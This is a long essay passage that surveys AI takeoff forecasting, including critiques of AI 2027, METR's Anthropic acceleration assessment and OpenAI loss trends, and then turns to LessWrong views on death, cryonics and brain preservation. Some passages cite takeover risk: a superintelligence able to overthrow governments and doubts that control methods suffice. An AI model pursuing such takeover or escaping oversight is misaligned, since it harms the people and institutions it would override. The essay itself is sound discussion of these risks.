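The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One version of the forecast assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, an infinite number of doublings fit into 45 months. Titotal pointed out that such a curve shoots up by about the same date almost regardless of how capable AI is now, so the date came mostly from the assumption rather than from evidence. The forecast's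 code also contained a second source of acceleration, and the resulting curve fitted past progress poorly.

The reason given for the shrinking doublings was that going from one-week to two-week tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one hour to two. Eli Lifland, who led the reply, acknowledged and corrected several of the errors. He kept the assumption as a serious possibility and maintained that a rough forecast was better than none. Titotal's objection seems right to me about this model. The skills argument gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, on which the forecast date depends heavily.

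Progress that summer also looked less dramatic. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August. Instead they were doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He concluded that AI was improving only somewhat faster than before.

In December 2025 the *AI 2027* team replaced its forecast with the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old forecast.

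### How automated research speeds up progress

In models of this kind, AI takes over part of the work of AI research, so the research goes faster and produces better training methods. A company can then build a more capable AI with the same chips, and that AI takes over more of the work. Forecasters often combine the number of chips and the quality of the methods into one measure, *effective compute*. A method that halves the computing power needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips.

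The work that AI can't yet do limits each step. Suppose coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 55% as long, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed. For research to go faster than that, AI must also get better at choosing and interpreting experiments, and the experiments still need chips.

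So these models need an estimate of how close AI is to taking over each part. The team first used time horizons, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which was titotal's complaint.

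By August 2026 the team preferred *uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at AI companies. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5. The team estimates how long the gain takes to double, then extends that trend. Successive doublings would raise the speed-up from 1.5 to 2, 3, 5 and then 9. Uplift is a more direct measure of what the model needs, but the team still has to extend the trend well beyond the data.

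### METR inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

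METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
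| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row suggests a much smaller change across the industry. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do. The figures also cover only well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, not the messier work that makes up much of research.

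METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It found no bottleneck likely to stop a further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. However, AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training by itself. Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press.

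Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

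In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration.

Forum members examined the public part of the data. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user redrew METR's graph without its trend lines. He thought the points fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced its bigger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure suggests.

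### Faster, but not yet a runaway

If Anthropic doubled its pace and 80% of that was due to AI, then AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the *AI 2027* team calculated that this was five months ahead of its scenario. The team had pushed its dates back in December 2025, but its updates in April and August 2026 had already brought them somewhat closer. Kokotajlo's forecasts show the change:

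| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median or best guess |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces its researchers too | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces its researchers too | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) attributes the April change partly to new measurements and partly to a judgment by Kokotajlo. He had thought that AI would need to complete three-year tasks reliably before it could replace programmers, but he lowered this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By November all three expected an AI that could replace human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

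A twofold speed-up doesn't by itself show that an intelligence explosion is coming. In the forum post *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates how soon AI will automate research from whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thought the evidence on timing was strong and moved his dates for automation much closer, but he changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would keep accelerating.

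He went through the loop in stages. Better models had added more useful research labour than he expected. That labour had roughly doubled the pace of research without a chip shortage getting in the way, which ruled out some economists' view that chips would hold research back almost completely. But a shortage could still slow research later. Some new methods might also work only on larger training runs, in which case clever AIs with a fixed number of chips would never find them. Whether the exponent in the takeoff equation is above 1 depends on these same uncertainties, which a single year of data can't settle.

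### OpenAI's prediction errors

Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI published a second kind of evidence. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent to guessing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually plot its logarithm, the pretraining loss, and lower is better.

OpenAI released this figure for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

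Ordinary human research could explain this steep section, though it looks like the bend in the curve that Yudkowsky predicted. A member who posts as gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, its president, had described the model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the steep section reflects OpenAI catching up, and the curve should soon flatten. The writer called this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and thought METR should have included it.

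Loss also misses much of what makes models more useful. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Its models still became far more useful because OpenAI was improving the later stages of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The test sample was small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

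METR has since tried to explain why loss broke its trend when two broad indexes of capability did not. Its hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure, so the data may get worse when people most need them.

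Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits based on loss, and to stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He also thinks AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's curve, but warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could obey a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

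### The case that the loop is weak

The research group Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can do the inventive part of the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and both fell far short.

This fits METR's findings better than it first seems to. AI can double a company's pace by doing a lot of coding and testing while people supply the ideas. But AI self-improvement can't run without people until AI supplies the ideas as well, and Epoch AI's result suggests that in October it was some way from doing so. That result covers only one task, though, and we can learn little from it about how quickly the gap is shrinking.

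Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that faster AI research will not lead to a fast takeoff. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research and expects rapid progress for a while. But he thinks each round of self-improvement loses some of its gains, because companies can automate only narrow parts of the research, a thousand agents working in parallel repeat one another's work, and everyone in a company competes for the same chips.

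Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argued more generally in 2014 that designing a mind twice as intelligent may be much more than twice as hard. If so, each AI will take longer than the last to design its successor, even though it is more intelligent. He pointed out that thousands of engineers at Intel were already designing better computers with the help of the ones they had designed before, and that this had not caused runaway improvement.

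Naam is probably right that good ideas get harder to find, but his conclusion holds only if the difficulty rises faster than the ability to deal with it. At Anthropic over the past year, ability seems to have risen faster. Intel is also a weaker example than it looks, because its chips didn't do the engineers' thinking. Lambert's objection is harder to answer. Nearly all of the friction he describes would get worse as AI does more of the work, and METR looked at a company where people were still doing the most important parts.

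The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel was once sceptical but now expects superintelligence by 2030. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) discusses a comment from a reader who used AI at work every day and saw no sign that superintelligence was near. Patel agreed with much of the comment. He had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work.

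Both things can be true if AI companies automate their own research before anyone automates ordinary jobs. AI research involves a lot of code and many results that a computer can score, and models are strongest at that kind of work. People in other jobs could then see little change until quite late. This also partly answers Lambert, because a company can use AI to improve the next AI without needing it to do everything, though it would still need AI that can do the parts where Epoch AI found it weak.

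### Which early claims have held up

So far Hanson has been right that ideas leak and that competitors stay close together. Christiano has also been right that people would build useful weaker systems before very powerful ones, and Goertzel that researchers would get to study the weaker systems first. Yudkowsky's picture of a small project whose program climbs from well below human level by rewriting itself has failed.

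But Yudkowsky was right about some things that his critics found far-fetched. A single general method with little built-in knowledge turned out to work for languages, mathematics and programming. AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected. AI also now contributes to its own improvement, which Caplan and others had treated as distant speculation.

The most important disagreement from 2008 is still unresolved. Nobody yet knows whether progress will speed up sharply once AI does nearly all of the research, or whether one company would then pull away from the rest. Secrecy could make such a lead more likely. Hanson's argument relied on competitors learning from each other, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to prevent.

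### One-year timelines

METR's assessment changed many people's forecasts within days. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that others were surprised, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing for months. He wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that his own timeline had similarly shortened, from years to possibly months.

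The most striking change came from Christiano, the forum's leading defender of a gradual takeoff, who now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

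Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during its development, and the American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. He also thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

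Christiano's warning fits poorly with his 2018 essay. In that essay, a takeoff is slow only if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and today's growth is far too slow for a four-year doubling. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, even though several companies and a series of weaker models had led up to it.

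Plenty of informed people still expect a longer wait. Jane Street, which hosted the 2011 debate, planned a new panel on the question for October 2026 with Kokotajlo, Greenblatt, the AI researcher Ege Erdil and one other person (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). Erdil later argued with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

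In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that some people had gone too far the other way and were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. He put the chance of an AI that can replace human researchers arriving that year at somewhat under 50%. He warned that the past data are noisy and that small differences in the rate of acceleration change the date a lot. He thought a plan was bad if it needed more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it would fall apart should nothing dramatic happen by then.

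## Why do many members see death as a problem to solve?

Many LessWrong members believe that death is bad at any age and that people should try to prevent it. Some hope that medical researchers will find a way to treat ageing, or that a superintelligence will. Others have arranged for an organisation to preserve their brains in case they die before either happens.

### From a funeral to a principle

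Yudkowsky's younger brother, Yehuda, died on 1 November 2004 at the age of nineteen. Yudkowsky (2004) told three transhumanist mailing lists in an angry, sad message. His family is religious, and at the funeral he had listened to rabbis offer comfort that he thought was false. He wrote that 1.8 people die every second, and that all the world's cryonics organisations had preserved about as many people as die in one minute. By 2024 the total was around 500 people, according to Fortune (2024), which is still fewer than die in five minutes at that rate.

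Nobody identified the body of Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda for three days, so cryonics was impossible. When the family gathered six months later to unveil the gravestone, an uncle asked how anyone makes peace with such a loss. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards, "You do not make peace with Death!" He gave $1,800 to his own institute in Yehuda's memory and suggested that anyone who objected to the institute could give to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports research on ageing.

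In 2007 Yudkowsky made the argument again without the grief. He wrote that you should pull a six-year-old off a railway track and cure a 45-year-old of a disease that is ruining his life. He insisted that the obvious answer is the right one in both cases, and that it stays the same for someone aged 95 or 150. If life is good at 20 and at 70, he argued, anyone who thinks it turns bad later should say at what age and why. He thought transhumanism was simpler than ordinary humanism because it applies the same rule without an age cut-off. He treated how long people can live as a separate question, which only experiments can answer.

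This is a strong argument against refusing treatment to a healthy 95-year-old. It is a weaker argument for a society in which nobody dies of old age, because pulling a child off the tracks harms nobody else, while very long lives might. Any such harm would have to be weighed against the benefits.

### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) is the best-known version of the case for treating death as a problem to solve. In the story, a dragon eats ten thousand people a day, and later a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims on time. When some engineers propose a missile, his adviser on morality objects that being eaten is part of human nature and that wanting to live on is undignified. A small boy at the hearing then says he wants his granny back. The missile takes twelve years to build and kills the dragon minutes after the last train arrives,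 and the king asks why they started so late.

In Bostrom's fable, the dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom took most of the adviser's phrases from real critics of life extension, and he cites the bioethicist Leon Kass. The kingdom spends a seventh of its income on managing the dragon, roughly the share of the American economy then spent on healthcare, and for a long time it spends almost nothing on trying to kill it. Bostrom calculated that if a cure for ageing came one year later, more people would die than live in Canada. He wanted to give people more healthy years and saw no point in adding years of illness.

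The fable makes the problem look easier than it is. The old people on the trains are as fit as the young, and one missile ends the killing for good. Ageing wears down many parts of the body at once, and there may be no single cure. This practical difficulty doesn't affect his claim that ageing is bad.

### Boredom, crowding, power and meaning

The classic argument that immortality would be boring comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who in 1973 discussed a character from a play who has been 42 for three hundred years and finds everything dull. He thought that anyone who kept the same character for long enough would run out of things worth doing, while someone who changed enough to stay interested might no longer be the same person. Yudkowsky replied in a series of essays on "fun theory", arguing that a mind that keeps growing will keep finding new challenges, as adults enjoy things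 that children can't. He accepted that someone who changed this much might no longer be the same person, but denied that this is a problem. Someone who did get bored could also choose to stop living, whereas people who die of old age have no choice.

About 132 million babies are born each year. If nobody died, a population of 8.2 billion would grow by 1.6% a year, which is slower than it grew in the 1960s, but it couldn't keep growing like that indefinitely. To avoid overpopulation, Bostrom suggested that people might have children later and less often, use resources more efficiently, or eventually settle in space. Having children later and less often would help most. If every couple had only one child, each generation would be half the size of the last. A population of 8 billion would then level off at 16 billion even if nobody ever died, though people would have to accept a world with few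 children.

Many people also fear that only the rich would benefit. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) surveyed American physicians about preserving patients. Of the 221 who left comments, 22 both defended a patient's right to choose preservation and worried about unequal access. The usual reply is that societies try to make expensive treatments cheaper, and nobody proposes banning heart transplants until everyone can have one. That reply doesn't address the more serious worry, which is that longer lives could keep dictators in power. Stalin, Mao and Franco all ruled until they died, and if they hadn't aged, someone would have had to remove them.

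Kass and others believe that having limited time makes people take their lives seriously. Bostrom mostly mocks this view instead of answering it. A better answer is that life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900. Much of the gain came from saving children, but adults live much longer too, and their lives don't seem to have become less meaningful. No one knows whether that would still be true of lives that lasted a thousand years.

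### What happens to a cryonics patient

For people who will die before anyone can treat ageing, the forum's main suggestion is cryonics. The process can legally start only after a doctor has declared death, so a team ideally waits near the dying patient. It then starts cooling the body and gives drugs to prevent blood clots, which would keep later chemicals from reaching parts of the brain. Next it replaces the blood with a cryoprotectant, a kind of medical antifreeze. With enough of it, the tissue turns into a glassy solid instead of forming ice crystals, which would tear cells apart. The team packs the body in dry ice and ships it to a storage site, where staff lower it into a large vacuum flask of liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, an article by staff of a rival company, describes these steps at Alcor, the leading American provider, and states that nobody knows how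 to revive a patient.

*The Total Cost of Biostasis* compares providers' prices as of September 2025. The figure for Sparks is newer and comes from Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services*.

| Provider | Service | Payment at death | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor, Arizona | Whole body, with a standby team | $220,000 | $675 a year at age 45 |
| Cryonics Institute, Michigan | Whole body, no standby team | $28,000 to $35,000 | $1,250 once, or $125 a year |
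| Cryonics Institute, Michigan | Whole body, with an outside team | About $113,000 | $125 a year |
| Tomorrow.bio, Germany | Whole body, with a standby team | €200,000 | €50 a month |
| Tomorrow.bio, Germany | Brain only, with a standby team | €75,000 | €50 a month |
| Sparks, Oregon | Brain only, chemical preservation | $45,000 | Optional |

Much of the money is for storage. In 2022, Alcor's *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums* allocated $115,000 of the $200,000 price of whole-body cryopreservation to a trust that pays for the patient's long-term care. Most members pay through life insurance that names the provider as the beneficiary. For Tomorrow.bio's whole-body service, premiums start at $30 a month for young, healthy people. Policies this cheap last only for a fixed term, and most young people will outlive them.

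Signing up for cryonics is also a chore. According to *Making your cryonics arrangements official*, part of a guide on the forum, Alcor sends new members about 60 pages of contracts. The contracts need two witnesses who are not relatives and, in most states, a notary.

### When is a person lost?

Cryonicists argue that legal death is the point at which today's doctors give up, and that this point has moved before. A stopped heart used to mean death, but now it often doesn't. In their view, a person is lost only when nobody could use any possible technology to work out what the brain was like from what remains. They call this information-theoretic death.

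The idea depends on the brain storing memories and personality in its lasting structure, mainly in how neurons connect, rather than in its electrical activity. Surgery offers some evidence for this. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that surgeons sometimes cool patients deeply and stop their hearts for half an hour. The brain's electrical activity stops, yet patients routinely recover in full, so whatever makes them who they are must survive without it.

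Yudkowsky compared the brain to a hard drive, which is quite difficult to erase so thoroughly that experts can't recover anything. He doubted that filling someone with cryoprotectant and cooling them would erase the brain that thoroughly by accident. One weakness of the comparison is that neuroscientists still disagree about how the brain stores a memory, whereas engineers know how a drive stores data and can therefore tell what is recoverable.

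Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, published a rebuttal of cryonics in *MIT Technology Review*, according to BioEdge, a bioethics site. He studies a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since the 1980s but still could not use it to reproduce the worm's behaviour, because the map leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes. Cryonicists can reply that the worm itself contains that information. Hendricks's example shows how little anyone can currently do with a brain's wiring, but it doesn't show that preservation destroys the information missing from the map.

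### Would the revived person be you?

Suppose the information does survive, and someone uses it to build a new brain or run an emulation. In his 2008 essays on quantum physics, Yudkowsky argued that the result would be you. He began his argument with an experiment on light.

Two identical photons reach a half-silvered mirror at the same moment from opposite sides. Each can pass through or bounce off. To predict the outcome, physicists give each possible route a number called an amplitude and add the amplitudes of all the routes that lead to the same result. In Yudkowsky's simplified version, passing through multiplies the amplitude by 1 and bouncing multiplies it by *i*, the square root of −1.

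There are two ways for one photon to end up on each side:

- both pass through: 1 × 1 = 1
- both bounce: *i* × *i* = −1

The sum is zero, so this never happens, and experimenters always find both photons on the same side. But the two routes cancel only if they lead to exactly the same result. If each photon had its own identity, "A on the left, B on the right" would be a different result from "B on the left, A on the right". Nothing would cancel, and the photons would end up on opposite sides half the time.

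Electrons are interchangeable, and so are atoms of the same kind, so there is no fact about which atom is which. Yudkowsky concluded that being the same person tomorrow must depend on the pattern your atoms form rather than on having the same atoms, and that a brain rebuilt with that pattern would therefore still be you.

The physics is sound, but it rules out only one theory of identity, which few philosophers hold. You might instead be a particular living body, or a process that has to continue without a break. Copying also causes trouble for the pattern view. If a machine scanned you painlessly and built a duplicate in the next room, you would hardly agree to be shot just because the duplicate would live on. And if someone built two people from one preserved brain, they could not both be the original, because they would be two different people.

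Derek Parfit, the philosopher who did most to develop such cases, concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. Both duplicates would have your memories and plans, and he thought this was about as good as ordinary survival. Many members agree with him. Others find the possibility of copies frightening. A reader of Song's *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* worried that strangers, who might not like them, would have a copyable version of their consciousness.

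How much the pattern view matters depends on the method of revival. Alcor hopes that future doctors will repair and rewarm the original brain, and the patient would then be in much the same position as someone waking from a coma. But anyone who expects to come back as an emulation needs the pattern view to be true.

### "You Only Live Twice"

Yudkowsky and Hanson both posted in favour of cryonics in December 2008, while they were still arguing about takeoff. Yudkowsky opened "You Only Live Twice" by saying that patients are not really dead when the law and the doctors give up on them. He knew more people who planned to sign up soon than people who already had, and he told his readers to sign up immediately.

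Hanson's support for cryonics is more surprising, because he is known for arguing that much of modern medicine does little for people's health. He accepted that freezing does a great deal of damage. But a body in liquid nitrogen barely changes for thousands of years, so it can stay there until the necessary technology exists. He also expected whole brain emulation, which would require future engineers to read the brain but not to revive it.

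In 2009 he estimated what a chance of revival is worth to someone who earns $50,000 a year and values each year of life at twice that. He counted each year of the new life as worth 2% less than the one before, so even an endless life adds up to only about 50 years' worth, or $5 million. He halved this because a person might only half identify with whoever wakes up. A 5% chance of the remaining $2.5 million is worth $125,000, about the price of the most expensive option at the time.

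### Working out the bet

The chance comes from multiplying several other probabilities. The figures in the table are only illustrations. The last row applies Hanson's $2.5 million and spreads the result over 50 years of payments, ignoring interest.

| | Sceptical | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team reaches the patient in time | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| The preserved brain keeps enough information | 5% | 25% | 60% |
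| The organisation looks after it until revival | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Someone can revive the patient, and does | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| **Chance of all four** | **0.03%** | **3%** | **31%** |
| **Worth per year of payments** | **$15** | **$1,500** | **$15,400** |

A young member of Tomorrow.bio pays about $710 a year in dues and at least $360 for insurance, or about $1,070 in total. At that price, cryonics is worth far less than it costs on the sceptic's estimates and far more on the optimist's. It is also worth buying on the estimates in the middle column, but halving any one of the four chances there lowers its value to $750, which is less than it costs. None of the twelve inputs is unreasonable, yet the final chances differ by a factor of about a thousand.

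There is a little evidence about the third row. Nearly all the organisations that froze people before 1974 failed, and of their patients only James Bedford, frozen in 1967, is still preserved. Later organisations have done much better. Alcor has existed since 1972 and has recently received a lot of money, according to Fight Aging!'s *A Reinvigorated Alcor and Growth in Cryonics*, written by an Alcor member. But small differences in the annual risk of failure add up over a long wait. An organisation with a 1% risk each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, while one with a 3% risk has a 5% chance.

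The inputs also depend on each other. If AI or medicine makes revival possible within forty years, the organisation has less time to fail, so multiplying the guesses as if they were independent can make the overall probability too low. Yudkowsky has complained that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. But someone who drops Hanson's 2% discount and assumes a million years of life can justify paying even at the sceptic's estimate of 0.03%. That reasoning is close to Pascal's mugging, where a large enough prize outweighs any doubt.

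### Reasons not to sign up

The charity argument is the most awkward one for people who make decisions by calculating expected value. Fifty years of cryonics at $1,070 a year costs $53,500. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that the best charities it has found save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, so the same money could save about ten people or more. In the middle column, it buys a 3% chance of one revival. Hanson answered that signing up helps others too, because storage gets cheaper per person as more people join. Members can also say that they are paying with money they would otherwise have spent on holidays, which is a fair description of how people budget but doesn't make cryonics a good way to save lives.

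Critics of cryonics also point to the damage freezing causes. In The Skeptic's *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death*, Wendy Grossman recalls a 2007 nanotechnology conference where an organiser told her that cryonics would need molecular machines, which still don't exist, to repair "whole-body frostbite". Deep cooling also cracks tissue. The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, says the cracks may not erase the information on either side but would make repair enormously harder. In August 2026 a Swiss foundation took delivery of the first unit large enough to store whole bodies at a slightly higher temperature, which should reduce cracking. University researchers quoted in ATP-Bio's *From Brain Preservation to Organ Banking* expect the immediate benefits of such technology to come from storing organs for transplant.

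The last worry is wishful thinking. People who badly want to live have a reason to overrate a procedure that might let them, and patients can't report that it failed. Yudkowsky advised people to ask what a belief leads them to expect. Revival is too far off to test, but researchers can test whether a method keeps the brain's wiring readable.

Aurelia Song, who runs a preservation company called Nectome, has described how she would test whether neurons can still be traced in brains preserved after a delay. Some laboratory mice have a few neurons that glow, so researchers know their exact shape. She would preserve the brains of such mice after various delays, hide the glow, trace the neurons from the remaining structure and compare the result with their known shapes. She said that a successful test would convince her. By March 2026 she hadn't run it, because it is harder than it sounds and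 she had been working on her own method instead.

### What members write about ageing

Cryonics is a backup for people who would rather not die at all. The forum's most ambitious writing on how to avoid dying is a 2020–2021 series by John Wentworth, who is better known there for his alignment work. He began by observing that the body constantly replaces most of its parts. Old people, for example, have more senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and inflame the tissue around them. Each of these cells lasts only days or weeks, so they can't have been piling up since youth. Something else must have changed that makes the body produce more of them or clear them more slowly.

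Wentworth therefore looked for damage that can last for decades. He mainly suspected transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. If a transposon copies itself in a stem cell, every cell descended from that stem cell inherits the extra copy. More active copies would mean more DNA damage, and eventually more senescent cells. If he is right, a drug that kills senescent cells would help for a while, but patients would have to keep taking it because the cause would remain. His argument is a good example of the forum's style, in which an outsider reads a large literature and reasons his way to a specific guess that only laboratory work can confirm or refute.

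Experts have been too hopeful about ageing as well. Bostrom cites a straw poll, published in 2004, from a conference of researchers on ageing. Most participants thought it at least "not improbable" that scientists could comprehensively rejuvenate middle-aged mice within ten to twenty years. The twenty years have passed, and nobody has done it. Bostrom also mentions early signs that monkeys live longer on very low-calorie diets. Two large studies followed, and only one found that the diet extended life.

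### Fixing the brain with chemicals

Some members now prefer to preserve the brain with aldehydes, chemicals that link proteins together and so hold a cell's structure in place. Laboratories have long used them to prepare tissue for microscopes. Sparks Brain Preservation pumps an aldehyde solution through the brain's blood vessels, removes the brain and stores it in fluid at refrigerator temperature. A summary of a magazine article, *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (Rowlands, 2026), mentions a woman named Gaspar who had her mother preserved this way and calls it a "triumph".

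Fixation preserves the brain's fine structure very well, but as far as anyone can now tell, it also permanently stops the brain's chemistry. Revival would probably mean scanning the brain and emulating it, which engineers are a long way from doing even for insects. In early 2026, a company Song helped found released a video of a simulated fruit fly driven by a model of a real fly's neural wiring. Some people called it an upload, while Song called it a "partial upload". Readers on the forum objected that a separate program produced the walking and that the simulated body could walk without the brain model.

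She announced Nectome's own service in March 2026, in the forum post *Less Dead*. The service uses aldehydes and cold storage to preserve the whole body. She presents it as cryonics without the Pascal's wager, because she claims it preserves every synapse. An earlier version of the method won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig's brain so that researchers could trace its connections. The initial price was $250,000, and early buyers paid about $100,000.

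The procedure has to begin within minutes of death, so Nectome accepts only people who plan their deaths under Oregon's law on medical aid in dying. The patient must be terminally ill and swallow the lethal drugs, and the team starts once a doctor has declared death. In the comments on *Less Dead*, a man who had waited for this since 1980 listed what he would have to do, ending with "lightly kill myself". He gave his existing cryonics membership only a 5% chance of working, but decided to keep it because it would cover him if he died suddenly.

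Another commenter examined the evidence from Nectome's new study, which used five pigs. The first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube, and the next three worked, the last of them 14 minutes after death. He thought this was a good proof of concept from people with a financial interest in it, but much too little evidence to support the claims. Nectome concludes that fluid no longer flows properly through the brain after about 14 minutes. But Sparks believes it may get good enough results up to 24 or even 48 hours after death, though it admits the science is not settled. If Nectome is right, neither company can help most people who die unexpectedly.

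### What 334 physicians thought

In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 334 American physicians about a hypothetical case of preservation. A team preserves an elderly patient within minutes of a cardiac arrest, and scans and biopsies then show that the brain is intact down to its synapses and important molecules. The physicians estimated the chance that the brain still held much of the information needed for memory and personality, so that the patient might one day be revived. Their median answer was 25.5%. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, neuroscientists gave a median answer of 40% to a similar question. Using 40% instead of 25% in the middle column of the table above would raise the overall chance from 3% to 4.8%.

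To get these numbers, the researchers told physicians to assume nearly perfect preservation, which real patients seldom get. The question also left out whether the organisation would survive or anyone would ever develop the technology. Tomorrow.bio still advertises that physicians see a relevant chance that "future revival" will work. When the researchers asked simply how plausible it was that preservation could allow some form of revival, 28% of the physicians called it plausible and 47% implausible.

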